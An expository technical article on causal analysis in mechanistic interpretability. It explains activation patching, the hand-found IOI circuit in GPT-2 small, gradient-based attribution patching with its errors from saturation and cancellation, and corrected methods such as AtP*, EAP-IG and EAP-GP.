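# Approximate metrics and heuristic search for causal analysis of large neural networks

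## Interventions on a network's parts and what they cost

Researchers use causal analysis to find out which of a neural network's internal parts produce a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into computations a person can follow. The basic experiment is an intervention. A researcher runs the network, replaces the output of one part with another value, lets the rest of the computation continue, and measures how much the final output changes. In a small network, a researcher can do this for every part in turn. A large language model has far too many parts for that, and they act in combination. Researchers therefore estimate most effects with approximate metrics that take little computation, and use heuristic search, which follows rules of thumb about where to look, to choose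 which parts to test exactly.

### A transformer as a graph of components

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input text, the prompt, into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector. That vector is the starting value of a running total at the token's position, called the residual stream, and each later part of the model adds its output to this total.

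The parts come in layers, and each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At each position a head forms a query vector, compares it with key vectors at the same and earlier positions, and brings over a weighted mix of those positions' value vectors. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the positions with the largest weights. The MLP transforms each position separately, by means of thousands of neurons. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update at token position $i$ and layer $l$ as

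$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ the summed output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ the output of its MLP. After the last layer the model turns the stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability.

Because the layers only add to the stream, a researcher can draw the model as a graph. The nodes are components, the parts chosen as units of analysis, and an edge connects one component to another if the first's output directly enters the second's input. The stream carries every contribution forward, so each head has an edge to every head in every later layer. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 144 heads and 9,504 edges between them. Including the MLPs or separating queries, keys and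 values adds more edges.

The researcher chooses how finely to divide the model. A component can be a whole layer, a head, a single neuron, or any of these at a single token position. In their survey of the field, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out that neurons are easy to enumerate, but the features a person would recognise often lie along directions in activation space that match no single neuron. Finding these directions requires an additional learned model. A finer division allows a more specific explanation but requires many more experiments.

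### Activation patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the usual example in this literature. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A prompt that shows the behaviour, like this one, is a clean prompt. A corrupted prompt differs from it in a controlled way and supplies the replacement activations. Wang and colleagues used the same sentence with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", which keeps the grammar intact but removes the repeated name that identifies the answer.

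The experiment also needs a measure of the behaviour, usually the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 prompts. On a prompt with that difference, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John".

Activation patching then goes as follows. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores the activation of component $n$. In a run on the clean prompt, the researcher overwrites the activation of $n$ with the stored value, and all later layers compute their outputs from the altered stream. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, a paper from Google DeepMind, define the effect as

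$$I(n; x_{\text{clean}}, x_{\text{corr}}) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{corr}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ is the output metric and $n(x)$ is the activation of $n$ on prompt $x$. The operator "do", from causal inference, means that the experimenter forces a variable to a value, regardless of what would normally determine it. If the patch lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.5, the effect is −1. The effect for the task is the average over many prompt pairs, and the absolute value of that average serves as a measure of the component's importance.

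Patching corrupted values into a clean run is noising. Denoising goes the other way and patches a clean value into a corrupted run:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x_{\text{corr}} \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{clean}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x_{\text{corr}})\big)$$

Noising and denoising would give the same measurement with the sign reversed in a linear model, but in a nonlinear one they can differ. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary". Noising one of them changes nothing, because the other still works, while denoising one restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, noising either one removes the answer, and denoising either one alone restores nothing. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that noising and denoising estimate different causal quantities in a transformer, and they describe noising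 as the current default for measuring importance.

### From mediation analysis to language models

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. James Robins and Sander Greenland defined "pure" direct and indirect effects in 1992. Judea Pearl later renamed them "natural" effects, according to *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015).

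Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own influence on the disease. To isolate the effect that runs through aspirin, one would withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken under the drug. With $x^*$ for no drug, $x$ for the drug and $Z_x$ for the aspirin a patient takes under the drug, the natural indirect effect on the outcome $Y$ is

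$$\text{NIE} = E(Y_{x^*, Z_x}) - E(Y_{x^*})$$

In medicine this quantity is hard to measure. Finding out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment requires treating that patient, who is then no longer untreated. Pearl therefore spends much of the paper on the assumptions under which data from different patients can replace the missing observation.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studied gender bias by treating a neuron or attention head as a mediator between the input sentence and the model's output. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" 0.14 times the probability of "she"; with "man" instead of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure how much of that change passes through one neuron, they kept the word "nurse", set the neuron to the value it takes on "man", and computed the ratio again. This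 is the same procedure as activation patching. Earlier researchers had forced single neurons on or off, but Mueller and colleagues credit the 2020 paper with making the causal approach popular.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used the same operation, which they called an interchange intervention, to test a stated hypothesis about the algorithm a network implements. For example, if a network adds three numbers and a group of its neurons stores the sum of the first two, then running it on 1, 2, 3 with that group's activations from a run on 4, 5, 6 should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

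Meng and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts such as the city the Space Needle is in. Instead of using a second prompt, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, then restored one internal state at a time to its clean value, a form of denoising. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15 and the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points.

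The terminology is not yet standardized. "Activation patching", "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" all name the same basic operation, and "natural indirect effect" can mean the result of noising or of denoising, depending on the paper's convention. "Noising" and "denoising" are less ambiguous because they specify which prompt the run starts from.

### A circuit found by hand

Because a list of important components does not show how they work together, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of components or edges said to carry out the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' search for the IOI circuit, the best-known example, shows how much labour and judgement it takes to find one manually.

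The search began at the output and worked backwards. The first step was to measure how much each head influences the logits directly, without passing through other heads. Ordinary activation patching cannot isolate this effect, because patching a head also alters every head that reads from it. A variant called path patching takes the head's output from the corrupted prompt, holds all other heads at their clean values, and records what reaches a chosen receiver. A further run then puts the recorded value into the receiver and leaves everything else clean. Each result is an average over more than 200 prompt pairs.

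The sweep with the logits as the receiver found three heads in the later layers that caused a large drop in the logit difference when patched. These heads attend mostly to "Mary", and further tests showed that they copy whatever name they attend to. The next sweep used these heads' queries as the receiver and found four more heads, which steer the first three heads' attention away from "John". Further sweeps traced the sources of those four heads' information back to the early layers. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 stands for head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

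| Class | Heads | Role on an IOI prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce a similar signal with the help of the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring the signal to the last position and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
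| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy the name when the Name Movers are out of action |

The main test of such a circuit is faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour remains after patching or removing everything outside it. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on three-name prompts. The logit difference changed by 0.46, or 13% of the original 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance by this measure.

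Researchers still use the task to try out methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because the answer is a single token, the sentences vary in controlled ways, and there are earlier findings to compare with. (The paper puts GPT-2 small's accuracy at about 80%. Wang and colleagues' figure is 99.3%, but they counted only whether "Mary" scored above "John".)

The circuit is a convenient reference, but it came from a heuristic search, so a method that returns a somewhat different set of heads is not necessarily wrong. Wang and colleagues followed the strongest influences at each step and ignored weaker ones. For example, they did not trace the inputs to the Name Movers' keys because they thought those keys were unlikely to carry much information about the task. They set the cut-off for Backup Name Movers at an effect of 2%, a choice they call arbitrary. The circuit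 contains no MLPs because they did not analyse them.

### Counting the interventions

A researcher can run the same sentence through the same network as often as necessary, with any activation set to any value, so Pearl's difficulty with the untreated patient does not arise. Vig and colleagues contrast this with what the statistician Paul Holland described in 1986 as the fundamental problem of causal inference, that nobody can observe the same unit under two different treatments. In a network, the researcher can compute the effect of one patch on one prompt pair exactly, up to rounding. The remaining difficulties are the number of such effects, their combinations, and getting from a large collection of effects to one explanation.

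Measuring the effect of patching one component on one prompt pair takes one forward pass, a complete run of the model on a prompt. Recording the clean and corrupted activations takes two more passes per pair. The total for $|N|$ components and $|D|$ pairs is therefore $(|N| + 2) \times |D|$ passes. Patching the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on 200 pairs requires 29,200 passes, which is easily manageable for such a small model.

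Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, since each neuron at each position is a separate node. At a thousand forward passes a second, testing every node would take a month on a single prompt pair and 17 years on 200 pairs.

Testing combinations of parts takes far more experiments than testing parts one at a time, and single effects don't reliably predict combined ones. When Wang and colleagues removed any one MLP from GPT-2 small, except the first layer's, the model still did well on the IOI task. When they removed all the MLPs after the first layer together, it could no longer do the task. Ruling out all such unexpected combined effects among the model's 144 heads would require testing $2^{144}$ subsets, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Even the 26 heads in the finished circuit have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues wanted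 to remove each of these subsets from both the circuit and the full model and compare the results, but they found the computation intractable and tried a sample instead.

A more limited search looks for a small set of heads, such as the ten with the largest joint effect. Ten heads can be chosen from 144 in about $8 \times 10^{14}$ ways, and Vig and colleagues note that choosing the best subset is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They used a greedy rule that starts with the head with the largest effect and repeatedly adds the head that increases the joint effect most. This doesn't guarantee the best ten, but it needs only 1,395 evaluations on each prompt pair, and in their experiment ten heads were enough to match the effect of changing all 144 at once. For neurons even the greedy rule required too much computation, so they ranked neurons by their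 individual effects and added them in batches of 96.

Even all of these numbers together would not amount to an explanation. Geiger and colleagues describe networks as "completely closed and controlled systems" in which the usual obstacles to causal inference are absent, and say the challenge is to abstract a simpler causal account from a mass of low-level detail. One score per component loses too much information for that purpose. The researchers built a small network with two internal representations that play different causal roles, and integrated gradients, a method that gives each representation a single score, could not distinguish them. More computing power would also not settle whether the evidence supports only one explanation.

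Researchers can reduce the computation in two ways. They can approximate each effect, as attribution patching does by using a gradient to estimate the effects of all components on a prompt pair from two forward passes and one backward pass. Or they can keep the exact intervention and test fewer candidates, either by following the strongest influences back from the output, as Wang and colleagues did, or by patching components in groups and examining only the groups with a large effect. Grouping is reliable as long as a group's effect stays close to the sum of its members' effects, though it can miss a strong positive and a strong negative component that cancel each other out in the same group.

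Many procedures combine approximate estimates with exact patching. Kramár and colleagues rank all nodes by a quick estimate, then verify the ranking by patching nodes exactly, starting from the top. Checking the thousand highest-ranked neurons takes a thousand forward passes per prompt pair, compared with 2.7 billion for the full sweep. Verification reveals estimates that were too high, but a component whose estimate was wrongly close to zero stays at the bottom of the list and goes unpatched. The procedure's usefulness therefore depends mostly on how rarely the estimate misses a large effect.

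## Estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component, instead of running the network separately for each one. A gradient is the rate at which the output metric changes as an internal activation changes. Multiplying this rate by the change a patch makes to the activation gives an estimate of the patch's effect. Nanda introduced the technique to interpretability in *Attribution Patching*, after working on it at Anthropic. Kramár and colleagues note that engineers had already used similar formulas to prune networks by deleting unneeded parts.

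### The first-order estimate

Let $a$ be the activation of component $n$ on the clean prompt and $a + \delta$ its activation on the corrupted prompt. Let $f(v)$ be the value of the metric when the model runs on the clean prompt with the activation of $n$ set to $v$. The exact effect of noising is then $f(a+\delta) - f(a)$. A Taylor expansion writes the first of these terms as a series around the clean value:

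$$f(a+\delta) = f(a) + \delta \cdot \nabla f(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots$$

The gradient $\nabla f(a)$ lists how fast the metric changes with each number in the activation. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives, which measure how those rates themselves change. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{corr}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})\big) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\bigg|_{\text{clean run}}$$

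Suppose an activation is (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 2) on the corrupted one. If the metric changes by 0.5 per unit of the first number and by −0.1 per unit of the second, the estimate is −2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.1) = −1.1. This would be the exact effect in a linear model. The version Nanda first described estimates denoising, using the gradient on the corrupted run and reversing the difference.

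One backward pass is enough for all components because the gradients share most of their calculation. Write $F_l$ for everything that layer $l$ adds to the residual stream, $J_l$ for the matrix of derivatives of $F_l$, and $g^{(l)}$ for the gradient of the metric with respect to the stream after layer $l$. The chain rule gives

$$g^{(l-1)} = g^{(l)} + J_l^{\top} g^{(l)}$$

The first term is the influence that travels along the stream past the layer, and the second is the influence that passes through it. A single backward pass from the output to the first layer gives the gradient at every layer, including the gradients for the heads and neurons inside it. Training uses the same pass to adjust a network's parameters, but here the researcher keeps the gradients of the activations. These gradients all describe the same unpatched run, whereas each exact patch changes what the later layers compute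 and so needs its own run.

The procedure requires one forward pass on each prompt in a pair and one backward pass, which takes about as much compute as two forward passes. For GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimated that this is 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position. Estimating the effects of Chinchilla 70B's neurons on 200 prompt pairs takes about as much compute as 800 forward passes. At a thousand passes a second, that is less than a second, compared with 17 years for exact patching.

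With several prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging. Otherwise, a component that raises the metric on some prompts and lowers it on others could score near zero. The resulting score estimates the average size of the component's effect, ignoring its sign, rather than the average effect.

### Small and large patches

A straight line follows a curve well over a short distance, so the estimate should work best for patches that change the stream only a little. Nanda found this pattern when comparing estimated and exact effects on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The approximation was good for the outputs of attention heads and for their queries, keys, values and attention weights, but bad for the entire residual stream and the output of the first MLP.

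Layer normalization is part of the reason gradient estimates are inaccurate for patches to the residual stream. It rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer processes it. Lengthening a vector has no effect if the next step rescales it, so the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero. A patch to one head is usually small and nearly at right angles to the stream, so the rescaling matters little. Replacing the whole stream can turn the vector through a large angle, and the gradient at the starting point then predicts the result poorly. Nanda had expected the estimates to be almost exact for patches to the stream near the last layer, since little computation follows them, but layer normalization made those estimates inaccurate too.

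The first MLP has a different problem. In GPT-2 small, it seems to act mostly as an extension of the embedding, the table that assigns each token its starting vector. Tokens are discrete, and a point halfway between the vectors for two names may not represent anything the model has learned to handle, so there is little reason to expect the metric to change smoothly along the line between them.

### From edge scores to a circuit

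Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges, a method they call edge attribution patching. Patching the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ changes only what $v$ receives from $u$, while every other component still receives the clean output of $u$. The estimate is

$$\hat{I}(u \to v) = \big(o_u(x_{\text{corr}}) - o_u(x_{\text{clean}})\big) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_v}\bigg|_{\text{clean run}}$$

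where $o_u$ is the vector that $u$ adds to the stream and $r_v$ is the input of $v$. That input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. Adding a small vector to one term of a sum has the same effect as adding it to the sum, so all edges into $v$ share one gradient, and no further backward pass is necessary. For the 9,504 edges between heads in GPT-2 small, at most 144 output differences and 144 input gradients are enough, or three times as many gradients if queries, keys and values count as separate inputs.

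The remaining work is to multiply each difference by each gradient. The number of products grows with the square of the number of components, and Kramár and colleagues calculate that in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, these multiplications already take more compute than preparing the differences and gradients.

To get a circuit, Syed and colleagues sort the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keep the top $k$. The method does not determine $k$. A small $k$ may omit necessary edges, and a large one includes edges that do nothing for the task. Syed and colleagues therefore reported results for every possible value of $k$.

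The method also fails with some metrics. Circuit searches often use the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. It is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so the unpatched run is at its minimum. The gradient there is zero, so every edge would get a score of zero. The logit difference does not have this problem.

### Poor estimates, useful rankings

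Syed and colleagues tested the method on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand: IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. In Greater-Than, the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In Docstring, it must complete the documentation of a Python function. The team treated the known circuits as correct and measured how many of their edges the method found, and how many other edges it included, as the cutoff moved down the ranking. Edge attribution patching did better than ACDC, a slower greedy search that patches edges exactly, on two of the three tasks. ACDC with KL divergence did better on the other.

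They then compared the estimates with exact patching on the Docstring task, which uses a small four-layer model, and found a weak relation. A straight line fitted to the two sets of scores had an $R^2$ of 0.27, so the estimates accounted for 27% of the variation in the true effects. Its slope was 0.531, so an edge with an estimated effect of 1 had a true effect of about 0.53 on average.

The low slope of the fitted line reflects scatter more than the general twofold exaggeration of effects that Syed and colleagues inferred. The slope of a fitted line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. An $R^2$ of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, which is close to the fitted slope, so the estimates and true effects must have had almost the same spread. Some large estimates were too high, though. When Syed and colleagues moved the activation on the worst outlier edge gradually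 from its clean to its corrupted value, the metric rose less than its initial slope implied. This edge and the other outliers they examined all started at the embeddings.

Such inaccurate estimates could still recover the known circuits because choosing the top $k$ edges depends only on how the estimates rank them. Doubling every estimate would leave the circuit unchanged, and so would any error that does not move an edge into or out of the top $k$. On the IOI task, most edges scored near zero, and only six edges outside the known circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25.

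The test also measured agreement with circuits that people had found, rather than with the exact effect of each patch. Nanda describes a case in which a wrong estimate helps. A backup head can adjust its attention so that the full patch produces almost no net change, but the metric may still have a steep slope at the starting point. The estimate then marks the head as important, and the hand-made IOI circuit includes such heads. Exact patching was still useful on the Docstring task, where running ACDC on the edges that survived the first cut gave better results than the estimates alone.

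The $R^2$ is a 2023 result from one task in one very small model. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measures the error for attention heads across more tasks and models. For the five heads with the largest true effects, the average error on IOI was between 15% and 22% of the range of true effects in five models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. On factual recall, also in five models, it was between 42% and 69%. The task may not be the only reason for the gap, because the corrupted IOI prompts swapped names while the corrupted factual prompts replaced a word with a random token.

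The estimates ranked heads better than these errors suggest. Zhang and Wang compared the estimated and true order of all heads using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The values ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. For GPT-2 small on IOI, the estimates identified 8 of the top 10 heads and 19 of the top 20.

### Saturation and cancellation

Exact checks of the top-ranked components miss important components whose estimated effects are near zero. Kramár and colleagues found two causes of these misses.

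The first is saturated attention. A head computes a score for each position and passes the scores through a softmax, a function that turns them into positive weights with a sum of one. If only one position's score changes, its weight follows the sigmoid curve

$$w = \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

where $s$ measures that position's score relative to all the others. The curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends, where the weight is close to zero or one.

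Suppose that patching a key moves $s$ from 6 to −2. The attention weight drops from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.878. The slope of the sigmoid is $w(1-w)$, which is only 0.00247 at $s = 6$. Multiplying this slope by the change in score, −8, gives a predicted change of −0.020. The estimate is more than 40 times too small, so a key that controls the head's attention looks irrelevant.

The error depends on the starting point. In the opposite direction, from −2 to 6, the slope is 0.105 and the prediction is 0.840, close to the true 0.878. From 0 to 6, the gradient predicts a change of 1.5, which is three times the true value and exceeds the largest possible change in an attention weight, 1. But reversing the patch does not always help. On IOI, Kramár and colleagues found that even a corrected version of their estimates performed notably worse for denoising than for noising, and they could not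 explain why.

Saturation affected the estimate in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, on a pair of prompts about which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in. The estimate ranked many components far too low, especially queries and keys, and patching these often caused large changes in attention.

The second cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. Suppose the direct effect is −1.00 and the indirect effect is +0.90, for a total of −0.10. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overestimates the indirect one by 10%, the estimated total is −1.00 + 0.99 = −0.01, a tenth of the true value.

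Kramár and colleagues looked for this pattern in three neurons whose effects attribution patching had badly underestimated. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. Indirect effects must therefore have canceled at least four-fifths of the direct effect in both. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. The balance between paths tends to vary between prompt pairs, so averaging over many pairs makes such underestimates less common.

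### The response of the downstream network

Saturation at a key or query occurs in the first calculation after the patch. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises later, in the response of the rest of the network. They start from the terms that attribution patching drops:

$$I - \hat{I} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

The first term is the quadratic part of the error. The remainder $\Phi$ shrinks with the cube of the patch size, so the quadratic term dominates when the patch is small enough. The Hessian $H$ describes the curvature of the whole path from the patched activation to the output metric.

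An MLP neuron receives an input $z$ and outputs $f(z)$, where $f$ is a fixed curve called the activation function. The neuron's local curvature is the second derivative $f''(z)$. Across three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Using $f''(z)$ to correct the estimates produced errors above 750%, much worse than no correction.

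This rules out the neuron's own curvature as a sufficient guide to the error, but it does not make that curvature unimportant. If $M$ is the metric as a function of the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2 M}{dz^2} = M'(f(z))\, f''(z) + M''(f(z))\, f'(z)^2$$

In the first term, the local curvature $f''(z)$ is multiplied by $M'$, the sensitivity of the rest of the network, which differs from neuron to neuron. The error can therefore correlate weakly with $f''(z)$ alone even where the activation function causes much of it. Other results in the same paper suggest that the activation function does cause much of the error. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for estimates that used the gradient at the neurons' inputs and 4.3% for those that used the gradient at their outputs. Patching a neuron's input has the same effect on the model as patching its output, so the two estimates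 differ mainly in whether the linear approximation includes the activation function.

The diagnosis is more secure for attention-head outputs because they enter the residual stream through a linear step, so all the curvature lies downstream. The median error across heads in Pythia-410M was only 4.1%, but individual errors can be much larger. For example, head 4.11 in GPT-2 small influences the answer mainly through later heads' attention. It is a Previous Token head in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, though Zhang and Wang label it a Duplicate Token head. Its true effect in Zhang and Wang's experiment was 0.765, but attribution patching estimated 0.174. The head ranked 7th by exact patching and 27th by the estimate, so a circuit made from the 20 highest estimates would leave it out.

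## Correcting the gradient estimate

Attribution patching measures the slope of the output metric at the clean activation and assumes that the slope stays the same up to the corrupted value. Researchers have tried to reduce the resulting error by computing the most sharply curved step exactly, measuring the slope at more points, changing how the backward pass calculates the slope, and adding a term for curvature. These changes can bring a component's score closer to the exact effect of patching that component alone, and they can produce a ranking whose top components work better together as a circuit. Some methods achieve only one of these improvements.

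### Exact attention weights and dropped layers

Kramár and colleagues make two changes to attribution patching, one to handle saturated attention and one for cancellation between paths. They call the corrected method AtP\*.

Queries and keys affect the rest of the model only through the attention weights, which take little compute to recalculate. AtP\* therefore computes the patched weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them. If a query has attention weights $A$ in the clean run, and $A'$ are the weights from combining the corrupted query with the clean keys, the estimate is

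$$\hat{I}_{Q} = (A' - A) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A}\bigg|_{\text{clean run}}$$

In the earlier example, patching a key moved a position's relative score from 6 to −2 and its attention weight from 0.998 to 0.119. Suppose the metric rises by 2 per unit of attention weight. Attribution patching predicts a change in weight of −0.020, and therefore an effect of −0.04 on the metric. AtP\* uses the true change in weight, −0.878, and estimates an effect of −1.76. Any remaining error comes from the computation after the attention weights.

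A key can change the attention weights at every later position, so its estimate is a sum over all of them. Kramár and colleagues found a way to compute this for all keys in time that grows with the square of the prompt length, rather than the cube, as with the obvious method. Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, on the prompts about Barcelona and Beijing, the correction accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking of attention components.

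The change that deals with cancellation is GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time setting to zero the gradient that flows through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. If $\hat{I}_{-\ell}(n)$ is the estimate for component $n$ without layer $\ell$, the score on a prompt pair is

$$\hat{c}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat{I}_{-\ell}(n)\big|$$

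The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping the component's own layer removes its effect altogether.

In the earlier example of cancellation, the direct effect was −1.00 and the indirect effect was +0.90. The gradient estimate of the indirect effect was +0.99, which made the estimated total −0.01. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. The estimated total becomes −1.00 if we drop that layer, 0 if we drop the component's own layer, and −0.01 if we drop any of the other ten. The GradDrop score is therefore (1.00 + 10 × 0.01) / 11 = 0.10. It equals the true size of the effect only by coincidence, and it would be lower in a deeper model. GradDrop scores are for ranking components, not estimating their effects, and here the score is well above zero.

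GradDrop needs $L$ extra backward passes, or about half as many if the implementation reuses intermediate results. In Pythia-12B, it greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that attribution patching had most underrated. It helped less over many prompt pairs, where cancellation partly averages out. For a large set of prompts, the query and key correction is usually the better use of compute.

Zhang and Wang later compared their own method with a version of AtP\* on Pythia-410M. That version reduced the error for attention-head outputs only from 4.4% to 2.9%. This is weak evidence against AtP\* because the query and key correction does not apply to head outputs, and because their version of GradDrop suppressed the gradients of components whose activations moved into a different region, instead of dropping whole layers.

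### Slopes along a path

The exact effect of a patch is the sum of all the small changes along the way from the clean activation $a$ to the corrupted activation $a + \delta$:

$$f(a+\delta) - f(a) = \int_0^1 \delta \cdot \nabla f(a + t\delta)\, dt$$

Attribution patching uses the slope at $t = 0$ for the entire integral. Integrated gradients, originally a method for measuring how much each input contributes to a network's output, averages the slope over several points.

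In the sigmoid example, one can divide the path from 6 to −2 into four equal sections and measure the slope in the middle of each, at 5, 3, 1 and −1. The slopes are 0.007, 0.045, 0.197 and 0.197. Multiplying each slope by the change in input across its section, −2, and adding the results gives −0.890, close to the true change of −0.878. The estimate from the starting slope alone was −0.020.

Using a separate path for every component in a model would take too much compute. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten steps per head require 10,240 backward passes on each prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days of GPU time per task. Patching each head exactly would take less compute, since it requires only 1,024 forward passes per prompt.

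Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, avoid this by moving all components at once. Their method, EAP-IG, adds integrated gradients to edge attribution patching (EAP). It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts, runs the model on the blend and records the gradients for every edge. With $z$ and $z'$ for the clean and corrupted embeddings, $o_u$ for the output of component $u$ and $r_v$ for the input of component $v$, the score is

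$$\hat{I}(u \to v) = \big(o_u(x_{\text{corr}}) - o_u(x_{\text{clean}})\big) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_v}\bigg|_{z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')}$$

Five steps were enough in their tests, so the method takes about five times as long as EAP. It also works with the KL divergence, because that metric's gradient is generally not zero on a blend.

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits from EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful on every task. When the model had to name a capital's country, they retained at least 20 percentage points more of the original behaviour at every circuit size. In a test of subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits retained none of the original behaviour until they contained about 1,000 edges, because EAP scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP too low. But on IOI, circuits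 from both methods levelled off at about 60% of the original behaviour, while circuits from exact patching scores retained more than 80%.

EAP-IG did not consistently estimate the exact effects more accurately than EAP, so accuracy is not a clear reason to expect better circuits from it. Its ranking of all edges was further from the exact ranking than EAP's, but it did better among the top 50 edges, and its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects on every task. Taking more steps would not make the scores converge on the exact effects, because EAP-IG computes each edge's gradient from runs in which every other component is also partly corrupted. Exact patching makes a single change and lets the other components respond to it.

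A simpler method, which averages only the gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts, captures most of the benefit. In tests by Hanna and colleagues, EAP-IG did better only on subject-verb agreement. On the sigmoid, the two-gradient average gives −0.430, which is only half the true change but more than 20 times the estimate from the clean slope alone.

For one edge on IOI, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, found that the gradient was close to zero along the first and last fifths of the straight path. They replaced the straight path with one that the model's own output determines. Let $G$ be the model's output and $x'$ the corrupted activation. From the current point $\gamma_j$, EAP-GP takes a step of fixed length in the direction that most quickly brings the output closer to the corrupted one:

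$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert}, \qquad g_j = \nabla_{\gamma}\, \lVert G(\gamma_j) - G(x') \rVert^2$$

With 2.5% of GPT-2 small's edges kept, EAP-GP's circuit preserved 80.1% of the model's behaviour on IOI, compared with 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for EAP. On Greater-Than, the figures were 99.8%, 97.6% and 96.3%, respectively. EAP-GP took 233 seconds on IOI, compared with 50 for EAP-IG and 13 for EAP.

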